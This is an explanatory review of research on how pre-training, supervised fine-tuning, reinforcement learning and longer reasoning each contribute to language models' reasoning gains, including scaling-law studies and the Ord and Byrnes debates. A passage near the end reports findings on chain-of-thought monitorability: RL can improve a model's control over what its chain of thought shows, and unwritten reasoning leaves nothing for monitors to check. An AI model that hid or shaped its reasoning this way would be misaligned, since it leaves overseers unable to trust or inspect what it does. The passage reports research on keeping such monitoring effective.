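When RL began before 10 billion tokens of pre-training, some runs succeeded and others failed with only the random seed changed, even though their rewards during training looked almost the same. In a post on an earlier version, *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026), the researchers explain that they ran four seeds for these early copies and reported the best. The 18% is therefore possible at that stage, but a developer should not expect to reach it with a single run.

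On the harder MATH problems, GRPO alone helped but still scored below the versions with SFT. A larger model, with 4 billion parameters, started from a higher score but didn't gain more from rewards. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematical text to the smaller model's pre-training, which meant more next-token prediction on relevant material, substantially increased the gain and brought GRPO alone level with SFT.

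Bansal and colleagues also found that when GRPO followed SFT, pass@1 rose but pass@32 fell slightly, a pattern known as sharpening. When GRPO started directly from a pre-trained copy, both rose. SFT also lowered scores on general tests by 4 to 8 percentage points, while GRPO left them almost unchanged. This suggests that the obstacle may be SFT just before reinforcement learning, rather than pre-training itself. Han and colleagues' vector experiment also supports this interpretation.

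However, SFT can't be the whole explanation for sharpening. Yue and colleagues applied GRPO directly to Qwen base models, and the base models still caught up with the RL-trained ones when given tens or hundreds of attempts. Zhao and colleagues also found a slight fall in pass@64 with no separate SFT stage. But their models' pre-training data included millions of worked solutions, and Qwen's developers have not disclosed the synthetic mathematics in their data. A "base" model may therefore already have had much of the imitation training that SFT would add. Bansal and colleagues' models were weak, which left plenty of room for pass@32 to rise, and a test with 32 attempts can miss a crossing that appears only with more attempts.

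Some forms of SFT limit the model less than others. The standard version in these experiments used one worked solution per problem. When SFT used all of the roughly 23 available solutions, it beat GRPO on pass@32 without any RL. Bansal and colleagues also tried averaging an SFT update and a GRPO update at every step. The combination had the best pass@32 of any method using one solution per problem and preserved the general scores, but its pass@1 was lower than that of either method alone.

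### Rewards during pre-training

Other researchers have changed pre-training itself so that ordinary text supplies the rewards. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025), the model writes a chain of thought before it predicts the next token, and the actual next token serves as the reference answer. *RLP* (2025) instead rewards a chain of thought by how much it improves the prediction. In the simplest form, the reward is

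$$r=\log\frac{p(\text{next token}\mid\text{text, chain of thought})}{p(\text{next token}\mid\text{text})}$$

If the chain raises the probability of the right token from 0.1 to 0.4, the reward is log 4, or about 1.39. If the chain makes no difference, the reward is zero. Unlike a right-or-wrong score, this reward gives partial credit, so a model can learn from small improvements. *RLP* reports better results than ordinary pre-training with the same amount of computation, and gains that lasted through post-training.

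In *PretrainZero*, Xing, Fan and colleagues have the model choose informative passages from Wikipedia, hide them, and reason about what is missing. This raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning across many subjects, by 8.4 points, and its average score on mathematics tests by 10.6 points. The method needs no answer key beyond the text itself. Despite its name, it starts from models already trained to predict text. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) also continues training existing models, using a judge model to choose among 16 sampled continuations of a text.

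These methods reward a chain of thought that helps to predict the next token. Such a chain need not be valid, because the next token may be a common mistake or an arbitrary choice of word. Moving rewards into pre-training therefore doesn't by itself train the model to reason validly.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, cast doubt on the idea that next-token prediction and reinforcement learning are opposites at all. Their algorithm raises the logarithm of $s(q)$, the probability that the model solves question $q$. The direction of that change is a sum over all right attempts $o$:

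$$\nabla_\theta \log s(q)=\sum_{o\ \text{right}}\frac{\pi_\theta(o\mid q)}{s(q)}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o\mid q)$$

The fraction is how often attempt $o$ occurs among the model's successes. The right-hand side is therefore the direction in which next-token training would move the model if the training text were the model's own successful attempts. In practice, the algorithm gives each right attempt a weight of one divided by the success rate, and each wrong attempt a weight of zero. With three right attempts out of eight, each right attempt gets a weight of 8/3. GRPO differs because it also makes wrong attempts less likely. But if one loss can serve for both pre-training and reinforcement learning, the loss can't be what impedes reasoning, and the cause would have to be the pre-training text.

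Song and colleagues tested mixing the stages of training. They trained a model with 124 million parameters on 20 billion tokens of general text and on worked solutions to logic puzzles, and rewarded it for solving new puzzles. The staged schedules followed the usual order, with the worked solutions after the general text and before the rewards. The mixed schedules included worked solutions in the last part of pre-training and again alongside the rewards. The best mixed schedules beat the best staged one, including on puzzles larger than any in training, although the staged model had been ahead on the basic puzzles before the rewards began. The researchers tried more mixed schedules than staged ones, which gives mixing some advantage when the best of each are compared.

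Adding general pre-training text during the reward stage helped the model keep its ability to predict such text, but in most comparisons it made the model worse at the puzzles.

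## How much of the gain comes from post-training and how much from scale

At least four things can make a new model reason better than its predecessor. Its base model may be larger or trained on more text. Reinforcement learning (RL) may have improved it. It may have been trained to imitate worked reasoning written by people or by another model. Or it may use more computation per answer, by writing a longer chain of thought or choosing among several attempts.

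These sources of gain depend on one another. RL can't reward a model that never succeeds, and a longer chain of thought doesn't help a model that only repeats itself. A 50-point gain therefore may not divide neatly into four parts. Researchers can still learn a lot by changing one or two sources and holding the others fixed.

### One base model before and after rewards

The cleanest early comparison is between DeepSeek-V3-Base and R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained from that base model using only RL. Both have the same 671 billion parameters and the same pre-training. RL raised single-attempt accuracy on AIME 2024 from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek reported that the RL run took about 101,000 GPU-hours, roughly 4% of the 2.7 million used for pre-training.

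Neither a better base model nor imitation can explain this rise of 62 points. Longer reasoning may explain much of it, because the average response grew from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over the first 8,000 updates. Some of the early improvement probably also came from learning to finish a solution and put the answer in the right place. Taking a majority vote over several attempts by R1-Zero raised accuracy another 9 points, to 86.7%, purely through more computation per answer, since the parameters stayed the same.

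Pre-training still mattered despite the 4% figure, because the same RL run on a network with random parameters would have achieved nothing. The comparison shows what RL added to one very strong base model, and is little evidence of what it would add to a weaker one.

Imitation can produce gains about as large as those from RL. In the steering experiments described earlier, the 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's solutions improved on its base model about as much as the one trained with RL alone. But R1 had learned from rewards, so imitation here passed on gains that RL had already produced in another model.

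### A joint law for pre-training and rewards

To find out how the value of RL depends on the base model, researchers have to vary both the base model and the RL training. Shen, Li and their co-authors did this with chess in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. Chess suits this kind of experiment because small models can learn to play it reasonably well and a program can check every move.

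The models came in ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, and were pre-trained on up to 52 billion tokens of human chess games. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then taught them to reason about chess puzzles using only moves, writing out several possible continuations before choosing one. The last stage was reinforcement learning (RL) with GRPO, which gave a reward of 1 only if the model found every move of a puzzle's unique solution. The 36 combinations of pre-training and RL covered four of the sizes, from 20 million to 680 million parameters.

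The analysis starts from a curve that Khatri and colleagues proposed in 2025 for the progress of a single model under RL:

$$R(C)=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{\gamma}}$$

Here $C$ is the computation spent on RL, $R_0$ is the score before RL, and $A$ is the ceiling that the model would approach with unlimited RL. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the computation at which the model has made half its possible gain, and $\gamma$ sets how steep the curve is. A model that starts at 20% with a ceiling of 60% and $\gamma=1$ reaches 40% at $C_{\text{mid}}$, about 56% with ten times as much computation, and just under 60% with a hundred times as much.

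Most of the chess runs ended long before the ceiling, in the part of the curve that is nearly straight when computation is on a logarithmic scale. The researchers therefore used a straight line, and let pre-training determine its height and its slope:

$$R(C_{\text{RL}},N,T)=f\big(L(N,T)\big)+g(N,T)\,\big(\log_{10}C_{\text{RL}}-\log_{10}C_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

$R$ is pass@1 on fairly difficult puzzles, $N$ is the number of parameters, $T$ is the number of pre-training tokens, and $L$ is the pre-training loss on games the model has not seen. $C_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference amount of RL compute, fixed at $10^{20}$ arithmetic operations.

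The first term is the score that a model reaches with exactly the reference amount of RL, when the bracket is zero. It depends only on the loss:

$$f(L)=\alpha_f+\beta_f\,e^{-\gamma_f L}$$

The lower the loss, the higher the score. The second term describes how quickly RL pays off, with $g$ as the gain from each tenfold increase in RL:

$$g(N,T)=k_0+k_1\log_{10}N+k_2\log_{10}T$$

The constants $k_0$, $k_1$ and $k_2$ come from fitting the law to the runs. If $g$ were 0.05, a model with a tenth of the reference amount would score 5 points lower than $f$ predicts for the full amount. In the fitted law, the number of tokens affects $g$ more than the number of parameters does, so a model that has seen more games starts higher and improves faster.

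The loss can in turn be predicted from size and data by a formula of a kind that researchers also use for language models:

$$L(N,T)=E+\frac{a}{N^{0.40}}+\frac{b}{T^{0.68}}$$

$E$ is the part of the loss that remains at any scale, because human players are not fully predictable. Doubling the parameters shrinks the second term by about 24%, and doubling the tokens shrinks the third by about 38%. Researchers can use this formula to estimate the result of a training plan before carrying it out.

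Pre-training loss predicted the score after RL very well. The magnitude of the rank correlation between them, which is 1 when one ordering exactly determines the other, rose from 0.93 at a reference amount of $10^{16}$ operations to 0.99 at $10^{20}$. But the 0.99 is partly based on extrapolated lines. Even 5,000 updates with responses of the maximum length would use less than $10^{19}$ operations for a 20-million-parameter model, so none of the smallest models came near $10^{20}$.

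Predicting runs left out of the fit is a better test of the law. When the researchers removed one run at a time and refitted the law, the typical error was about 1 percentage point if they supplied the run's measured loss and 2 points if they predicted the loss as well. When they removed all the runs of the largest model size, the error for that size was nearly 5 points, so applying the law to models thousands of times larger is risky.

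### Dividing a training budget

In the same experiments, the best share of computation to use for RL grew with the total budget. With a small budget, longer pre-training helped more than starting RL earlier. Among the best runs of the 20-million-parameter model, RL's share rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. Under the fitted law, the best share is about 20% at the budget where a 50-million-parameter model is the best choice, and about 28% at the budget where a 680-million-parameter model is.

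These shares count arithmetic operations. RL often uses hardware less efficiently than pre-training, so its share of time or money could be larger.

The shares also apply only to pass@1. RL hardly changed pass@16 in the larger models, and sometimes lowered it slightly, while more pre-training kept raising it. Someone who cares about the range of puzzles a model can ever solve would therefore use less RL than someone who cares about its first answer. Yue and colleagues' crossing pass@k curves suggest the same for language models.

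Before RL, models that had imitated reasoning had lower pass@1 than models that had imitated only the winning moves, but at the larger sizes they had higher pass@16. The researchers used the reasoning version for every RL run, so their law can't show how much imitating reasoning contributed to the final score. They also report that an intended adjustment for longer texts was missing during SFT. Adding it helped small models most, so the omission may have distorted the comparison between sizes.

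To test the law outside chess, the researchers pre-trained a language model with 1 billion parameters, mostly on mathematical web pages. They saved 14 checkpoints between 10 and 200 billion tokens, gave each the same SFT, and then applied RL with about 25,000 mathematics problems. Again, lower pre-training loss predicted a higher score after RL, and checkpoints with more pre-training improved faster. This is some evidence for the law, but loss and the number of tokens change together along a single run, so the experiment can't separate their effects. It also can't show the effect of model size, because every checkpoint has the same number of parameters.

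### What rewards changed in the chess models

Chess also offers a way to test whether RL merely sharpens a model, because a position has only a few dozen legal moves. The researchers sampled 128 chains of reasoning per puzzle to estimate the probability of each move, then compared the models before and after RL. If RL simply sharpened the earlier model, the new probabilities would follow a power law:

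$$\pi_{\text{RL}}(\text{move})\propto\pi_{\text{SFT}}(\text{move})^{\alpha},\qquad \alpha>1$$

On average, RL sharpened the model in this way, and $\alpha$ increased during training. But a single exponent fitted only moderately well, and the best exponent varied a lot between positions.

RL's effect on move probabilities depended on the difficulty of the puzzle. On easy puzzles, RL mostly raised the probability of a correct move that was already among the model's top three. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised a correct move from a probability below 5% into the top three. But it also often made the model's top choice more likely when that choice was wrong, while the correct move stayed outside the top three. These cases help to explain why pass@16 stayed flat even though RL brought some correct moves into the top three.

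A move with a probability of 4% would appear at least once in 16 attempts about half the time, so raising its probability strengthens a move the model can already produce. Sharpening the distribution over individual moves doesn't fully explain the change, because raising every probability to the same power can't change the moves' order. Sharpening the distribution over complete chains of reasoning could change that order, though, and power sampling does this kind of sharpening with a base model's solutions.

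In this experiment, RL improved the models' ability to choose between lines of reasoning more than their ability to follow a long one. After RL, the models considered more alternatives, proposed better moves for both sides, and more often chose the best line they had considered. But the maximum depth of their search hardly changed, and they still had trouble finding continuations of more than five moves.

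### Ord's case that RL scales poorly

In October 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord argued that RL has mainly helped language models by letting them think for longer, and that further RL will be very expensive. He starts with Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model that Anthropic had released that year. When its accuracy is plotted against the number of tokens it wrote, the earlier model without long reasoning falls slightly below the trend line. That vertical gap is what training added at the same answer length. The rest of the gain comes from writing longer answers, up to 30 times as long in one case.

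| Test | Gain at equal length (points) | Gain from longer reasoning (points) | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| Practice AIME problems | 4 | 45 | 92% |

Anson Ho and Arden Berg of the research group Epoch AI had earlier attributed about half of the gain to each cause. Ord attributes less to training because the reasoning model produced about twice as much text as the earlier one even with its reasoning mode switched off.

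The split assumes that the October 2024 version of Claude Sonnet 3.5 was the starting point for Sonnet 3.7. A full comparison would also need to show how well the earlier model would do if it wrote 30 times as much. If it would gain 25 points on the MATH problems, longer thinking deserves most of the credit. If it would gain only 2, most of the improvement needs both RL and length, and crediting it to length alone is arbitrary. Ord accepts that RL made the long chains useful. The point about costs holds either way, because someone has to pay for the extra tokens every time the model answers a question.

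Ord then compares the returns to RL with the returns to thinking time. In charts that OpenAI published with o1, a hundredfold increase in computation per answer raised accuracy on AIME from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in RL raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Accuracy rises about half as much with each tenfold increase in RL, so the same gain takes twice as many tenfold increases. At that rate, 10 times as much RL improves accuracy about as much as 3 times as much thinking, and going from 20% to 80% takes about 10,000 times as much RL. A later chart for o3 fits this estimate fairly well, with a rise from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

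To compare RL with pre-training, Ord uses other people's estimates that a hundredfold increase in training improves performance about as much as a thousandfold increase in thinking. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about a hundredfold increase in pre-training. Getting a gain of the same size from RL would then take about 1,000,000 times as much RL.

So far this inefficiency has hardly mattered, because RL started from almost nothing. Increasing spending on RL tenfold, from 1% of the cost of pre-training to 10%, raises the total cost of training by only 9%. Once the two cost the same, another tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord concluded that cheap gains from RL would soon run out.

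### Replies to Ord

Thinking time may not be able to replace RL, though, because accuracy eventually stops rising however long a model thinks, and RL may raise the level at which it stops. A pre-trained model given a hundred times as much thinking time would not necessarily match a model trained with RL, even if thinking time and RL seem interchangeable while accuracy is still rising. Karan and Du's results with power sampling support Ord on an easier test, but other researchers found that power sampling recovered little of the gain from RL on AIME problems.

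Another reply concerns the reason for the shallow slope. Ord had linked it to the small amount of information in a reward. But if RL always needed 10,000 times as much computation as pre-training for the same improvement, its curve would lie further to the right and have the same slope. Growing response length could make it shallower. If the length of a response grows in proportion to the number of updates $n$, the total number of tokens grows as $n^2$, so a hundredfold increase in computation pays for only ten times as many updates. If accuracy rises with the logarithm of $n$, this halves its slope against computation:

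$$C\propto n^2\quad\Rightarrow\quad \log n=\tfrac{1}{2}\log C$$

Ord agreed that this could explain a large part of the pattern. If so, the poor scaling is partly due to how developers run RL, and they could improve it by limiting the length of responses or adding training problems so that the model doesn't overfit to a small set. The critic who raised these points guessed that RL needs 1.5 to 2 times as many tenfold increases as pre-training, instead of Ord's 3. Ord's estimate of a million would then fall to between 1,000 and 10,000, so it depends heavily on a rough conversion.

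A third reply disputes Ord's premise that the scaling of pre-training had stalled. Ord meant that the computation used for leading models was growing less than threefold a year, down from more than tenfold, and that each increase seemed to bring less practical benefit, not that the scaling laws had failed. More recent data are evidence against this premise. In November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reported the pre-training losses of 13 OpenAI base models since GPT-3.5, all tested on a fixed sample of the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted a trend to these losses.

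Log-perplexity, the average loss per token, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, a year of progress made a typical 100-token passage about 9 times as probable in the first period and about 6 million times as probable at the newer rate. Raschka (2026) takes these data from inside a leading company as support for the claim in the paper's title, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*.

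The slow first period is roughly what Ord described in 2025, but a forecast that assumed it would continue would now be wrong. The faster fall in loss doesn't have to come from greater scale, because better data, new architectures and more efficient algorithms also lower the loss. A commentator quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) considers such efficiency gains a very large part of recent acceleration. OpenAI's sample contains only code, so it may not show how fast models are improving at predicting mathematics or ordinary prose.

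### Byrnes's case that imitation does most of the work

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes agrees that RL matters in practice, but argues that language models still get most of their abilities from imitation, by which he means pre-training and SFT together. Pachocki similarly describes most other methods as ways of "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of data.

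Byrnes's argument rests partly on how little information RL supplies. A right-or-wrong score carries at most one bit, and about 0.47 bits if the model succeeds a tenth of the time. The model gets only one such score for a 9,000-token response, while pre-training on a text of the same length gives it 9,000 tokens to compare with its predictions. Byrnes suggests that RL might supply only 0.01% of the information even if it took half of all training computation.

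The obvious objection is that some information matters much more than other information. Most of what a model learns from text is particular facts, such as the speciality of a certain bakery. A procedure for checking a proof may take far fewer bits to describe yet affect thousands of answers. Byrnes accepted part of this objection and changed a heading about RL's contribution to capabilities so that it referred only to information.

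Byrnes also measures each stage by how much it raises the probability of success:

$$\text{bits}=\log_2\frac{p_{\text{after}}}{p_{\text{before}}}$$

Suppose a random network would complete a task with probability $10^{-100}$, a pre-trained model with probability 0.1%, and the same model after RL with probability 90%. If we measure each gain in bits, as the base-2 logarithm of the factor by which the probability rises, pre-training adds about 322 bits and RL about 10.

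This measure is less informative about deduction than it looks. A network that writes fluent nonsense has already gained hundreds of bits over one that writes random tokens, without becoming any better at inference. RL's contribution also grows with the length of the task. If a derivation takes 20 steps and RL raises the success rate of each from 10% to 95%, the probability of completing it rises from $10^{-20}$ to about 36%, a gain of 65 bits. Byrnes can reply that a random network's chance of writing the derivation is lower still, so pre-training would keep its lead. But for someone who wants to know whether the steps are valid, those 65 bits may matter more than all the bits gained by learning to write English.

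Another piece of evidence is that people can still read most chains of thought. The usual reward ignores wording, so Byrnes expects a model shaped mainly by RL to drift towards strings that look random to people. Critics answer that readable text can still be compressed, incomplete or unrelated to the computation behind it. Mathematicians also write down new ideas in familiar terms. Byrnes replies that readable text rules out only a complete transformation by RL, and that small changes in how the model thinks could go unnoticed. Readable reasoning can also be invalid, so this evidence is more about where the style comes from than whether the model deduces.

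Byrnes also cites the studies by Yue and colleagues and by Karan and Du, and the finding that RL mainly teaches models when to use mechanisms they already have. These results come from fairly small, older models with public weights, and Byrnes warns against relying on them too heavily when judging the strongest current models.

It can make sense for companies to use a large part of their computation on RL even if RL contributes little of a model's ability. A company deciding how to spend its next million dollars cares about the improvement that money will bring, not the total each stage has contributed so far. Pre-training may have supplied most of a model's ability and still offer less for the next million than RL does, because its returns have diminished. In the chess law, likewise, the best share of the budget for RL rises as the budget grows, although the score after RL still depends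 strongly on pre-training loss.

### Reasoning without written steps

Imitation seems to teach models more than how to write like people who reason, because it also helps them solve problems without writing anything down. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) studied how each part of training affects a model's ability to solve problems without a chain of thought. This ability closely tracked improvements in pre-training, with lower-perplexity base models leading to models that were better at unwritten reasoning. RL, by contrast, could make models better at controlling what appears in their chains of thought. draganover (2026) collects further evidence linking perplexity to unwritten reasoning in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*.

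This fits the chess models, whose pre-training loss predicted their scores after RL. It also bears on the question of circuits, because a model that answers without writing out steps has to do all its reasoning inside the network. If this ability improves mostly through pre-training, then at least some of the circuits for inference seem to develop as the model gets better at predicting text, before any RL. But the model could also get a right answer from memory or a spurious rule, and there are no written steps to check for this.

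The link isn't purely an effect of scale either. Wang, Pachocki and colleagues found that some architecture changes also improve unwritten reasoning. According to draganover, GPT-6 Astra is reportedly a looped transformer, a network that passes each token through the same layers several times. Looping gives a model more computation per answer without adding parameters or written tokens. Someone comparing models by the length of their chains of thought would miss this extra computation, and might attribute the gain to pre-training or RL.

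### Why frontier scores can't settle the matter

When a company releases a stronger model, all four sources of gain have usually changed at once, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributed. In Ord's analysis of GPT-5, o3 needed about three times as many tokens to match GPT-5 on two tests. Ord would expect this if GPT-5 had received ten times as much RL as o3, but a better base model or better SFT data could have had the same effect, and OpenAI had not published how much RL either model received. The same problem applies to the machine-checked proofs of 2026.

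A full comparison would need a version of one model for every combination of the four sources of gain, with each either present or absent. That makes 16 versions, and the public normally sees two.

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that pre-training loss doesn't depend on the RL stage, which makes it a useful addition. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve in response to OpenAI's, and both curves fall over time. If two models had the same loss but very different mathematics scores, a better base model would be unlikely to explain the difference. But the two companies' losses can't be compared directly unless both use the same text and count tokens in the same way.

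Less information is available about how much computation goes into RL. A chart in xAI's launch video for Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that RL had used about as much computation as pre-training. For the leading models of 2026, Byrnes cites an outside guess of 20% and says the true share could be above half. Even an exact figure wouldn't show how much of the gain came from RL, because a few per cent of the computation can change a score enormously, as it did for R1-Zero.

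The stages of training are also becoming harder to tell apart. Developers fine-tune new models on solutions written by RL-trained models, and such text can also enter pre-training data. A lower pre-training loss may then be partly due to the rewards used to train an earlier model. Byrnes counts imitation of another company's RL-trained model as RL, so two SFT runs that look identical can be classified differently depending on who or what wrote the solutions.
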